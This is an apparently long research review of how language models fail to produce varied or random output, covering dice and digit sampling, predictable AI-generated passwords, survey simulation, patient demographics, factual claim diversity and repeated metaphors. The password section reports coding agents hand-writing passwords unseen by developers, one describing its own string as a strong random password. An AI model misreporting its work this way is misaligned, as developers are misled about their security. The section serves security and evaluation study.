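Models fail at these requests even when they understand them. Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate calls for each of several simple targets, including the digits 0 to 9 and the standard bell curve, and read the models' reasoning. In one summary of that reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gives each digit a one-in-ten chance and then picks 7. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes a random number generator that has just returned 3, but its final answer is 8. The reasoning is text generated by the same model, so it can describe a generator that never ran. In the formal tests on Qwen3 and Gemini models, Gemini 3.0 Pro's bell curve came closest to its target, but a correct sampler would deviate that much only about once in 10⁴¹ tries.

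Models may favor numbers such as 7 and 42 because those numbers are common in the training data, but the order of the options can also bias the answers. When Gu and colleagues asked for an even choice among "left, right, up, down, fire", "up" came out most often. When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the answers shifted to "left" and "right". In both cases, options near the middle of the list came out more often, so a test that uses only one order can make a preference for a position look like a preference for a word.

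Gu and colleagues also tested a scenario in which concentration helps an attacker. A model acts as a security patrol and chooses one of four servers to inspect. The prompt asks it to choose each server with equal probability, so that an attacker who watches the patrol can't exploit a pattern. If the model does this, an attack on any one server succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%. An attacker who noticed this and targeted D would succeed 99.9% of the time. The equivalent figures were 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each individual inspection was still valid, because the model was allowed to choose any server.

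The most informative experiment supplied the randomness from outside. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to use it. Given 0.639 and seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts, found the part that contained 0.639 and answered "purple", the fifth colour. With this help, Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or more passed the tests for both digits and the bell curve. When the models had to invent the starting number themselves, the bias came back, because they kept inventing the same few. They can evidently turn one distribution into another by calculation, and what they lack is a random input. (Gu and colleagues cite work in which special training taught small networks to randomise, but they doubt that this would be easy for current language models.)

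### Passwords that look random

People who ask for a password need randomness for a practical purpose. The security company Irregular gave several models the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times each, in a new conversation every time. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* prints all the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced the password `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` 18 times in 50. The password manager KeePass and several other strength calculators rated this kind of password at about 100 bits of entropy, which would make it as hard to guess as one picked evenly from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Strength calculators are another per-output metric. They look at the length and mix of characters in one password, so they miss repetition across outputs.

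The strings have other regularities that make them look more random than truly random strings. None of the 50 contains the same character twice. If a generator picked each of the 16 characters with equal probability from the 70 that Irregular assumes, only about 16% of its passwords would have no repeats.

The printed list contains 30 different passwords, of which one appears 18 times, three appear twice each and 26 appear once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that Claude's next password would not be on the list is the share of the 50 outputs that appeared only once, 26/50 or 52%, with a typical error of at most 11 percentage points. Irregular later generated ten more passwords at a higher temperature, and six were new, which is reasonably consistent with the estimate. Claude can therefore produce many more passwords than these 30, but an attacker who tried the most common one first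 would succeed about a third of the time.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely repeated a whole password. GPT-5.2 often offered several passwords per reply, so Irregular listed the first from each reply. Only one password appears twice in GPT-5.2's list of 50, and Gemini's 50 are all different. A tester who looked only for exact repeats would find almost nothing wrong. But 44 of GPT-5.2's passwords start with a lower-case v, and 20 of them start with the same seven characters, `vQ7!mZ2`. Of Gemini's passwords, 41 start with K or k, compared with the 3% or so expected if all 70 characters were equally likely. A Good-Turing estimate on whole strings puts the chance that the next password is new at 96% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Gemini. Those figures are probably about right, but a new password that follows a known pattern is still easy to guess.

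Irregular estimated the strength of Claude's passwords by calculating the entropy of the characters in each position and adding the results. The first character had 2.08 bits, compared with 6.13 if 70 characters were equally likely, and the whole password had about 27 bits instead of 98. This method treats the positions as independent, which tends to overstate the total. Entropy is also a poor summary of the risk here. Twenty-seven bits correspond to about 134 million equally likely passwords, but guessing the most common password works 36% of the time. Top share is more useful because it measures the chance that an attacker's first guess succeeds.

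Irregular estimated the entropy of one 20-character password from GPT-5.2 using the token probabilities in OpenAI's API, which cover the five most likely tokens at each step. The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password. At one position, the digit 2 had a probability of 99.7%. Twenty bits correspond to about a million guesses, which an ordinary computer could make very quickly. The estimate comes from a single reply, in which the probability of starting with "v" was only 46%, whereas 88% of the 50 sampled passwords started with it.

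Irregular ran the main test at a temperature of 0.7, which its coding agent had picked without anyone noticing at first. It then tried Claude's minimum and maximum temperatures with ten calls each. The favourite password appeared in all ten replies at 0 and in two at 1. Irregular concludes that temperature makes no real difference at the top of the range, but ten calls are too few to support this. Two out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 56%, and even 18 out of 50 leaves a range of about 23% to 51%.

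The calls to Claude also went through Amazon's cloud service without the system prompt that Anthropic adds in its own apps, so the apps may behave differently. Irregular, as a security company, benefits when people worry about passwords. But it published every string, so readers can check the main finding themselves, and even a 23% share would be disastrous for a password.

### Leaving the draw to a tool

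A language model that can run code can call a random number generator instead of generating the numbers itself. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the usual practice where statistical accuracy matters. It would remove the problem wherever a system actually does it and the generator works.

When Gu and colleagues told Gemini models that they could write and run code, the models consistently wrote a suitable call to Python's random number library. The results were still the same from run to run, which a tester who read only the code would have missed. Gu and colleagues suspect that the environment running the code reset the generator to the same starting point each time. They fixed this by telling the models to start the generator from something that changes, such as the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction reliably, but Gemini 2.5 models did not always.

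The best evidence on whether systems use a tool unprompted comes from Irregular's trials of coding agents, which can run commands on a computer. Claude Code usually made up the password itself when it ran on Opus 4.5. On Opus 4.6 it usually called `openssl rand`, a standard secure generator, but it made up the password when the prompt said "suggest a password" instead of "generate a password". Google's Gemini-CLI switched with the same change in wording. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes wrote its own string, which it described in its reasoning as a strong random password.

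Wording also mattered in larger jobs. Some agents usually generated the password properly when asked to set up a "secure" database server, but might write it themselves when asked to set up a database server and then add an administrator account. A developer who didn't read the code wouldn't know that the agent had done this. Irregular gives no rates, so its examples show that the behaviour occurs and depends on wording, but not how common it is.

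Some of these passwords have reached public code. Irregular searched public code on GitHub for fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches. GitGuardian, a company that monitors public code for leaked passwords, built statistical profiles of how different models write passwords. The profiles identified the right model 55% of the time. According to a summary on daily.dev, GitGuardian applied them to 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and flagged 28,000, fewer than one in 1,200, as written by language models. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 1,200 would flag that many even if language models had written none of them, so the total can't be used to estimate prevalence without the classifier's error rate.

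Passwords are also a favourable case for the objection, because the word "password" implies randomness and a standard tool exists for generating them. A request for an exam question or a description of a person in a coat is less likely to make a system call a random number generator, although neither audit measured this. The findings of the tool-free audits therefore probably apply more to such requests than to an agent told to roll a die.

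The evidence is also ageing. The OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026) dates press coverage of Irregular's study to 18 February 2026, and the newest proprietary models in the sampling tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced them, and there seem to be no published tests of the same kind on models released since mid-2026. There is little reason to expect general progress to fix the problem, since GPT-5.2 passed fewer of Zhao and colleagues' tests than the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's patrol was easier to exploit than Gemini 3 Flash's. Better tool use could still hide the problem from users who explicitly ask for random numbers.

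## Comparisons with people and with the web: surveys, patient cases and factual answers

The share of Americans who want more spending on schools, or of heart-failure patients who are women, can't be calculated the way the odds of a die roll can. Researchers therefore take the reference distribution from surveys, health statistics or web pages, and errors in those sources can make a system look better or worse than it is.

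### Asking a model to answer as a group

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes a typical survey question, which asks what priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education. Among respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% were against it. A system that always gave the most popular answer would have a total variation distance of 0.46 from the respondents' answers. A system that chose each of the four options equally often would be closer, at 0.38.

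The question comes from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Santurkar and colleagues assembled it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) and found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, but researchers still use the questions.

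Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested two ways of making a model answer for a group. One names the group in the prompt, as in "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." The other also supplies the group's real answers to the five most similar questions, which usually brought the model's answers closer to the group's. The paper also compares three ways of getting a distribution from the model: reading the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, asking it to write 30 answers in a row, and asking it to state the percentages.

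The table shows the average total variation distance from people's real answers. The questions came from OpinionQA, from international surveys and from a new survey about books.

| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

All three models did worse on token probabilities than an even split among the options, which had a distance of 0.363. These probabilities also matter when many users each ask for a single answer. The models described public opinion much better than they sampled from it, just as Gemini gave each digit a one-in-ten chance and then picked 7. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) still treats this as the standard finding and describes the token probabilities as too concentrated on one or two options.

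Adjusting the temperature cut GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273. Temperature can't change which answer ranks first, so GPT-4 must have had the answers in roughly the right order but put far too much probability on the top answer. Llama 3 70B's distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, but this is weak evidence about the model because the chosen temperature was evidently a poor fit. A high enough temperature would have produced an even split and a distance of 0.363.

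Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate the percentages. On the OpinionQA and book questions, their estimates had a distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers don't find this reassuring, because people are known to be bad at guessing what the other party thinks, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

### Distance from people and concentration

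A model's answers can be far from the human distribution without being too narrow. When Meister and colleagues asked models to rate books as Democrats would, the models overestimated Democrats' interest in reading them. On average, 25% of the simulated answers were "very likely to read", compared with 12% of real Democrats' answers, and 13% were "very unlikely", compared with 33%. The simulated answers covered the whole scale but were too concentrated at the "likely" end.

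This matters for interpreting the largest comparison so far, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests, and tested 45 models. A model's score is essentially

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model no closer to people than an even split scores 0. The denominator is an average over the dataset, because the formula is undefined when people split evenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.80, and GPT-4.1 scored 34.55. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Additional reasoning made almost no difference.

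These scores are weak evidence of mode collapse. Total variation distance doesn't show whether a prediction is too narrow, too flat or centred on the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues also asked the post-trained models to state percentages, which measures what a model can report about people rather than how it would answer the questions itself.

Their more relevant result comes from comparing 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 1 is an even split. Above that, the base models did better. The education question has a normalised entropy of 0.74. Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to post-trained models following the instructions better but spreading their answers less. However, they read the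 base models' answers from token probabilities, so the two groups differ in how they were measured as well as in how they were trained.

### A correct average with too little spread

Suppose half of a group rates a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5. The average is 3. A model that answers 3 for everyone matches this average, but its answers have a variance of 0 instead of 4, and nobody in the group gave that answer.

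Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found a milder version of this in data on planned purchases of instant noodles. In an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, 52 people stated how many packs they would buy under each of 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift. Moon and colleagues gave ten models the respondents' profiles and the promotions, then compared the models' answers with the respondents'. Earlier studies had mostly compared averages. Exceptions such as Bisbee and colleagues' *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) typically relied on public surveys that models may have seen in training.

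The table shows three of the models, along with two artificial predictors that Moon and colleagues built from the human answers. The Wasserstein distance measures the difference between the full distributions, here in packs.

| Predictor | Error in the average | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Correct average for each promotion, no spread | 0 | 2.67 |
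| Real answers pooled over all promotions | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The predictor with perfect averages had a larger distance than eight of the ten models. Among the models, Qwen3-VL-8B had the best averages but only the fourth-best distribution. Shifting all its answers to correct the average would still leave a distance of at least 1.08 packs (1.81 minus 0.73), so the shape of its distribution must be wrong too.

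Moon and colleagues conclude that the models in general lose the spread of human answers, but their figures don't establish this for every model. GPT-5.2's distance is only 0.07 larger than the error in its average, so buying too many or too few packs on average could explain nearly all of it. Its answers may also be too narrow.

In a separate question about whether to buy any noodles, four of the models chose to buy under every promotion. Their purchase rate was still within 4.8 percentage points of the human rate, because people bought about 95% of the time. The models matched people best when choosing among three brands, where several came closer to people than the pooled answers did. The prompt helped them by including each respondent's own brand preferences as percentages.

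The human data are also a weak reference. All 52 respondents were in their twenties, and 35 were men. The same people answered under all 12 promotions, so any quirks of this small sample appear both in the pooled answers and in the distributions used to judge them. This gives the pooled answers an advantage over any model, so the models' failure to beat them on quantity is weaker evidence against the models than it seems.

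### Why simulated respondents vary less

Some narrowing may come from the task itself. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with conventional statistical models trained on survey answers, and found that the predictions of both varied too little. Both had to predict a person's answer from limited information, which pulls predictions towards the average.

The variance of a population's answers is the variance between the average answers of different kinds of people plus the variance among people of the same kind. If a profile of age, sex, party and other traits explains 20% of the variance, even a simulator that gives the best possible single guess for each profile will reproduce only that 20%. To reproduce the rest, it would have to give different answers to the same profile in the right proportions. This requires the kind of random draw that models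 handled badly with dice and passwords.

In this study, the language models had more realistic variety than the conventional models, but their individual predictions were less accurate. The variance of gpt-oss's answers was 0.85 times the human variance, and Gemma 3's was 0.67 times. Editing the models to remove the effects of safety training raised the ratio to 0.90 for gpt-oss but lowered it to 0.45 for Gemma 3, so safety training doesn't seem to narrow opinions uniformly. Variance was nearly normal for partisan questions but much lower for questions about personal judgements.

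*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) measured how much answers to the same short description of a person varied. It collected 200 answers to each description, and the post-trained models' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's. Base models' answers varied more, but many more of them were invalid, so some of the extra variety was probably noise.

### Errors in the survey

Even a perfect model would not match a survey exactly, because a survey samples only part of the population. In Meister and colleagues' book survey, 346 people each rated 26 of 235 books, giving about 38 ratings per book. A group containing half of those people would provide about 19. With that few ratings on a four-point scale, a model that exactly matched the group's true opinions would still differ from the survey by an average distance of roughly 0.15. Sampling error could therefore explain much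 of a distance of 0.25, but not a distance of 0.55. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reduces this problem by estimating the human distribution from the full survey, even when it tests models on a small sample of respondents.

A larger sample doesn't help if respondents give answers that they think will make them look good, or if they differ from the people who don't respond. The choice of measure can also change how closely models appear to match people. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulated surveys of security experts, found that models looked close to people on a measure of relative similarity, but a chi-square test on the same answers showed large mismatches for most models.

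Whether a model should match the population may depend on its use. A researcher who asks for simulated voters needs the right proportions, but someone who asks an assistant for advice on a policy probably doesn't want a randomly chosen citizen's opinion.

### Patients in invented medical cases

Medical teachers use short descriptions of invented patients, and some now have language models write them. *Assessing the Potential of GPT-4 to Perpetuate Racial and Gender Biases in Health Care* (Zack and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple test of these descriptions. The researchers had GPT-4 write many cases of the same condition and compared the patients' demographics with those of real patients.

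Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, repeated the test on GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o. They adapted ten of Zack and colleagues' prompts and sent each one 100 times for each of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, which gave 15,000 cases per model.

Men made up 901 of GPT-4's 1,000 heart-failure patients and 878 of its 1,000 patients with high blood pressure, compared with about half of real patients with each condition. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17. Its heart-attack patients were 93% male, compared with about 61% of real ones. A doctor who reviewed the cases one at a time would miss these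 imbalances.

Krieger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. If a single token determines the patient's sex, a model that produces 90% men at that temperature would produce about 82% at a temperature of 1, which is still a very large skew.

The right reference is debatable here too. The real figures come from national health statistics and a database of hospital admissions, which don't count exactly the same thing. A teacher might also deliberately choose typical patients. Krieger and colleagues suspect that the models learned from medical writing in which women were underrepresented. If so, the cases could match that literature and still mislead students about whom they will treat. None of this is likely to explain a 40-point gap. But both models are old, and there appears to be no comparable count for their successors.

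### Counting the claims in factual answers

Factual answers can be correct but repetitive. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that a system can narrow people's access to knowledge by repeatedly giving one valid explanation when several exist. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tried to measure this by the variety of claims about the world in a set of outputs.

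The study covered 155 topics and 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. Thirty of the topics were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and the other 125 were people and events associated with 12 countries. Each topic went into 200 prompt templates taken from real user chats, such as a request to write an essay about the topic. Every model answered both from memory and with retrieval, where the prompt included passages from web pages. This produced 1.7 million replies, which works out to one for each combination of model, topic, template and setting.

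Llama 3.1 70B broke the replies down, three sentences at a time, into 70 million claims. A smaller model then grouped claims together if it judged that they implied each other. To limit the work, it compared each claim only with the six most similar ones. Wright and colleagues treated each group as an outcome and used the entropy of the distribution of claims across groups to calculate the effective number of outcomes. Ecologists call this number Hill–Shannon diversity.

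The grouping was good but imperfect. A model judge, which Wright and colleagues had compared with human annotators, rated the groups 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, but judged that about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in an existing group. Missing these matches makes outputs look more varied than they are. The rule for matching claims is also strict. "Claude Shannon was born in 1916" and "Claude Shannon was born in April 1916" would count as different, because the first doesn't imply the second. More detailed writing will therefore look more diverse.

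Wright and colleagues also corrected for sample size, because a thousand claims may include almost everything a repetitive model would generate on a topic but only a fraction of what a varied one would. They estimated each sample's coverage, which is one minus the missing mass, and reduced the models' samples until their coverage was equal.

### The gap to web search

For comparison, Wright and colleagues extracted claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic, searched from the US on 1 January 2026. The effective number of claims per topic averaged 3,110 for the web pages and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model.

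Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reports that GPT-5's information was at least 18.7% less varied, which reverses the comparison. Wright and colleagues consider the measured gap a minimum because the web sample had lower coverage than the models' samples, so it missed more of the available claims.

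Statistical models of the results gave these average differences in the effective number of claims, relative to a typical level of about 900 without retrieval:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| With retrieval, compared with the same model without it | +657 |
| Small model (up to 8 billion parameters), compared with a medium one | +219 |
| Large model (27 billion or more), compared with a medium one | −186 |

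Newer models were generally more varied than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that models don't steadily become narrower, though the result depends on the measure. When Wright and colleagues used a common alternative, the average similarity in meaning between whole replies, GPT-5 was still more varied than GPT-4o, but most of the trend over time disappeared, as did the effects of size and retrieval. They trust the claim-based measure more, partly because the similarity score between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation was 0.94 out of 1.

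Retrieval helped more where the search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics. The United States was among the countries that gained most, possibly because the search ran from there. In a comparison with Wikipedia, the models' answers from memory reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language edition for five of eight countries, and no country showed a significant difference in the other direction. All the prompts were in English, so the answers might differ for someone who asks in Korean or Portuguese.

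### Variety and accuracy

The web is an imperfect reference. Web pages often copy one another, but this doesn't explain the gap, because copying lowers their effective number of claims and makes the models look better by comparison. Differences in length may make the models look worse. The web pages averaged 12,836 tokens but had a median of 2,132, so a few must have been extremely long, while Wright and colleagues limited each model reply to 2,100 tokens. Those long pages could supply many details that no short essay would include.

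The study also pools replies to 200 different prompts, so a person who sends one prompt repeatedly would probably see fewer distinct claims than these figures suggest. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages or sends 200 prompts about the Berlin Wall, so the comparison is closer to what many people would learn collectively than to what one person would.

Wright and colleagues did not measure accuracy, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. False claims count towards variety as much as true ones, so even rare errors can raise measured variety substantially. Suppose a model draws its claims evenly from 1,000 true ones, giving an effective number of 1,000. If it instead draws 10% of its claims evenly from 10,000 different errors, the effective number rises to about 1,740.

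Wright and colleagues suggest that large models are less varied because they memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic. But small models may only seem more varied because they make more mistakes, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to the web, where some of the extra claims will be wrong.

Narrower output can also be better. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared models' outputs with the training data available for each task. They found that models wrote efficient code more often, which is an improvement, but also wrote only positive reviews of books with a mixed reception. For factual answers, researchers could test whether narrowing is an improvement or a loss by checking a random sample of the claims that appear on the web but never in a model's replies. If most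 of those claims are true and relevant, the model is leaving out knowledge that its users might want.

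## Repeated sampling of open-ended requests: metaphors, poems and stories

A request such as "Write a metaphor about time" has no agreed reference distribution, because nobody knows what share of the answers should compare time to a river. Researchers can still send the request many times and measure how similar the replies are.

### Turning replies into similarity scores

An embedding model is a program that converts a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers compare two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

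cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity over all pairs of replies to one request is a common measure of how repetitive the replies are.

If every pair with the same idea scored 1 and every other pair scored 0, this average would be the collision probability. Embedding scores don't separate pairs that cleanly. Suppose pairs with different ideas average 0.7 and the overall average is 0.8. Then half of all pairs share an idea if same-idea pairs average 0.9, but 83% do if same-idea pairs average 0.82. The average is hard to interpret until someone has measured how pairs with different ideas score on the same request.

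### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied this method to requests from real users. They started with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept short, harmless English messages to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o sorted these into 8,817 requests with one good answer and 26,070 with many. The main experiments used 100 of the open-ended requests, such as one for a motto for a self-help page and one for a description of a phone case.

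Three people judged whether each of the 100 requests was open-ended, and a majority said yes for 89% of them. They also judged how many reasonable answers each request allowed, choosing "more than 20" in 35% of their judgements and "fewer than 3" in 19%. Some repetition is therefore unavoidable on part of the set.

More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For the 25 models in the main results, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, had an average similarity of 0.81, and both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" for the phone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

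Jiang and colleagues overstate their case when they describe their sampling as maximally aggressive. Their top-p of 0.9 removes the least likely tokens, so the models' full output distributions must be somewhat more varied than these samples.

Models also repeated themselves when requests were reworded. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and 42 models answered each version 20 times. The average similarity was 0.821 between replies to the same wording and 0.781 between replies to the original and replies to a paraphrase. A user who rewords a request without changing its meaning will probably get much the same answer.

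The models' replies were barely more varied on requests where people saw much more room for variety. Replies averaged 0.800 on requests for which at least one judge thought more than 20 answers would do, and 0.837 on the others. This comparison needs no outside baseline, but the judges often disagreed about how much room there was.

The study also looked at the models that developers use to score replies during training. It collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared the averages with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. Human and model scores correlated less among replies that people rated about equally good. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training may therefore favour one reply over others that people like just as much. This would fit the theory of reward-based training, but the lower correlation is weak evidence that it happens. Any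 judge's scores will correlate less with human ratings when the replies hardly differ in quality, because there is less variation to predict.

### What should different ideas score?

As a baseline for the 0.8 figure, Jiang and colleagues paired replies at random across requests. In the current version of their paper, they report that all such pairs fall between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is far too easy. A random pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere. Two people's answers to the same question would also be more alike than that, because they would be about the same thing.

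The re-analysis instead measured how similar replies to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues had privately shared the replies, which came from 43 open-weight models. The re-analysis identified different ideas in two ways. The first method grouped the replies' embedding vectors into clusters for each of 50 requests and compared replies from different clusters. This is partly circular, because it uses the same vectors to define the ideas and to measure their similarity. For the second method, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 100 replies to each of 15 requests and assigned each reply to one core idea.

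| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues' figures) | not given | 81% | 61% |

Two replies with different ideas may therefore well have a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between models. The lower end of that range is about the level expected for replies with different ideas, so it is not evidence that those models share ideas.

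Pairs in the last row still exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it appeared against the original baseline.

Even this remaining excess is hard to interpret as a measure of shared ideas. Some of it may reflect one model's consistent style, because the last row comes from replies by the same model, whereas the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models and mostly join two models with different styles. Jiang and colleagues' text also describes the 61% as a share of pairs, but the caption of the chart it summarises refers to average similarities for each request. If the 61% is a share of averages, the ratios compare different units.

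Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well cosine similarity separates pairs with the same idea from pairs with different ideas. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen same-idea pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-idea pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. The median over the 15 labelled requests was 0.727, so cosine similarity is useful but far from reliable.

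Similarity scores can also be too low for replies that share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new replies to "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 models. Their published averages imply a similarity of about 0.69 between replies from different models, which is roughly what the table shows for replies with different ideas. Yet about four in five of the replies compared time to a river, so around 65% of pairs from different models must share that comparison. Differences in length and format can evidently lower the score.

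Another of the original measurements has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar replies to each request from the pool of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. If every model had its own style of answer, the count would be one, so they interpreted eight as convergence. But 50 replies drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models on average. Eight is not close to either figure, and there is no figure for what 25 properly varied writers would produce.

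### One dominant metaphor

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the time metaphor. They report that 1,250 replies from 25 models form just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The evidence is a plot made by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The plot shows only two of these directions, so it may leave out most of the variation.

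The two directions captured between 25% and 41% of the variation in the new replies from 15 models, depending on the topic and the embedding model. They captured only 18% to 19% in the shared replies to the time prompt. Three clustering methods that used far more of the dimensions each found more than two clusters in both sets.

The number of clusters depends heavily on the method and its settings, so the clustering is weaker evidence than it seems. For the shared replies, the three methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the shared set to the size of their own set, two of the methods found at most three clusters.

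Claude Fable 5 read each reply and recorded everything it compared time to. In the shared set of 2,150 replies, 90.2% compared time to a river. A thief was the second most common comparison at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in 3.3%. In the newer set of 750 replies, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100% because some replies contain several metaphors. As a check, a separate copy of the model relabelled 100 replies from each set without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed on whether a river was present for all 100 of the newer replies and 98 of the shared ones.

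The two-cluster description is wrong for both sets, mainly because there is one big cluster. The replies therefore look more concentrated than Jiang and colleagues said. This doesn't quite prove that their original plot was misleading, because the 43 models in the shared set are not the 25 in the plot.

The remaining variety comes mostly from models that list several metaphors in one reply. In the newer set, 132 replies did this, with an average of about 4.6 metaphors each. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed several 86% of the time, and OpenAI's models never did. With these lists included, the effective number of comparisons is 6.23. Among the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1% and the effective number falls to 1.86. Two of these single-metaphor replies drawn at random would make the same comparison about 73% of the time.

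The relevant figure depends on the user. Someone who receives five metaphors can pick an unusual one, so a list does offer variety, but less than the count of distinct comparisons suggests, because 79 of the 132 lists also included the river.

Time is also an extreme topic. Schaeffer and colleagues requested metaphors about 12 topics chosen in advance and had Claude Fable 5 assign one idea to each of 100 replies per topic. It did this for two samples, and the table gives averages for some of the topics.

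| Topic | Share with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% | 1.6 |
| Time | 68.0% | 1.6 |
| The Internet | 62.5% | 2.4 |
| Love | 41.0% | 3.3 |
| Ambition | 29.5% | 3.8 |
| Nature | 23.0% | 4.9 |

The effective numbers are probably too low, since the calculation leaves out ideas that appeared in fewer than ten replies. Even so, a topic where one idea covers 23% of replies from 15 models is very different from one where one idea covers 70%, so the time example can't represent open-ended requests in general.

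The newer replies also address the objection that the original models are old. The 15 models include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, and the average similarity among one model's replies was 0.805, about the same as in the original study. Most of the 15 came out after the models Jiang and colleagues tested, so nothing here suggests that newer models have fixed the repetition. (None of them is from the generation that came out in mid-2026 or later.)

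How people would answer these prompts remains unknown. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might use it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the prompts, but discarded the data because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models. Without a human sample, the 80% of replies that use river metaphors could match the human rate or far exceed it.

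### Different decoding and different wording

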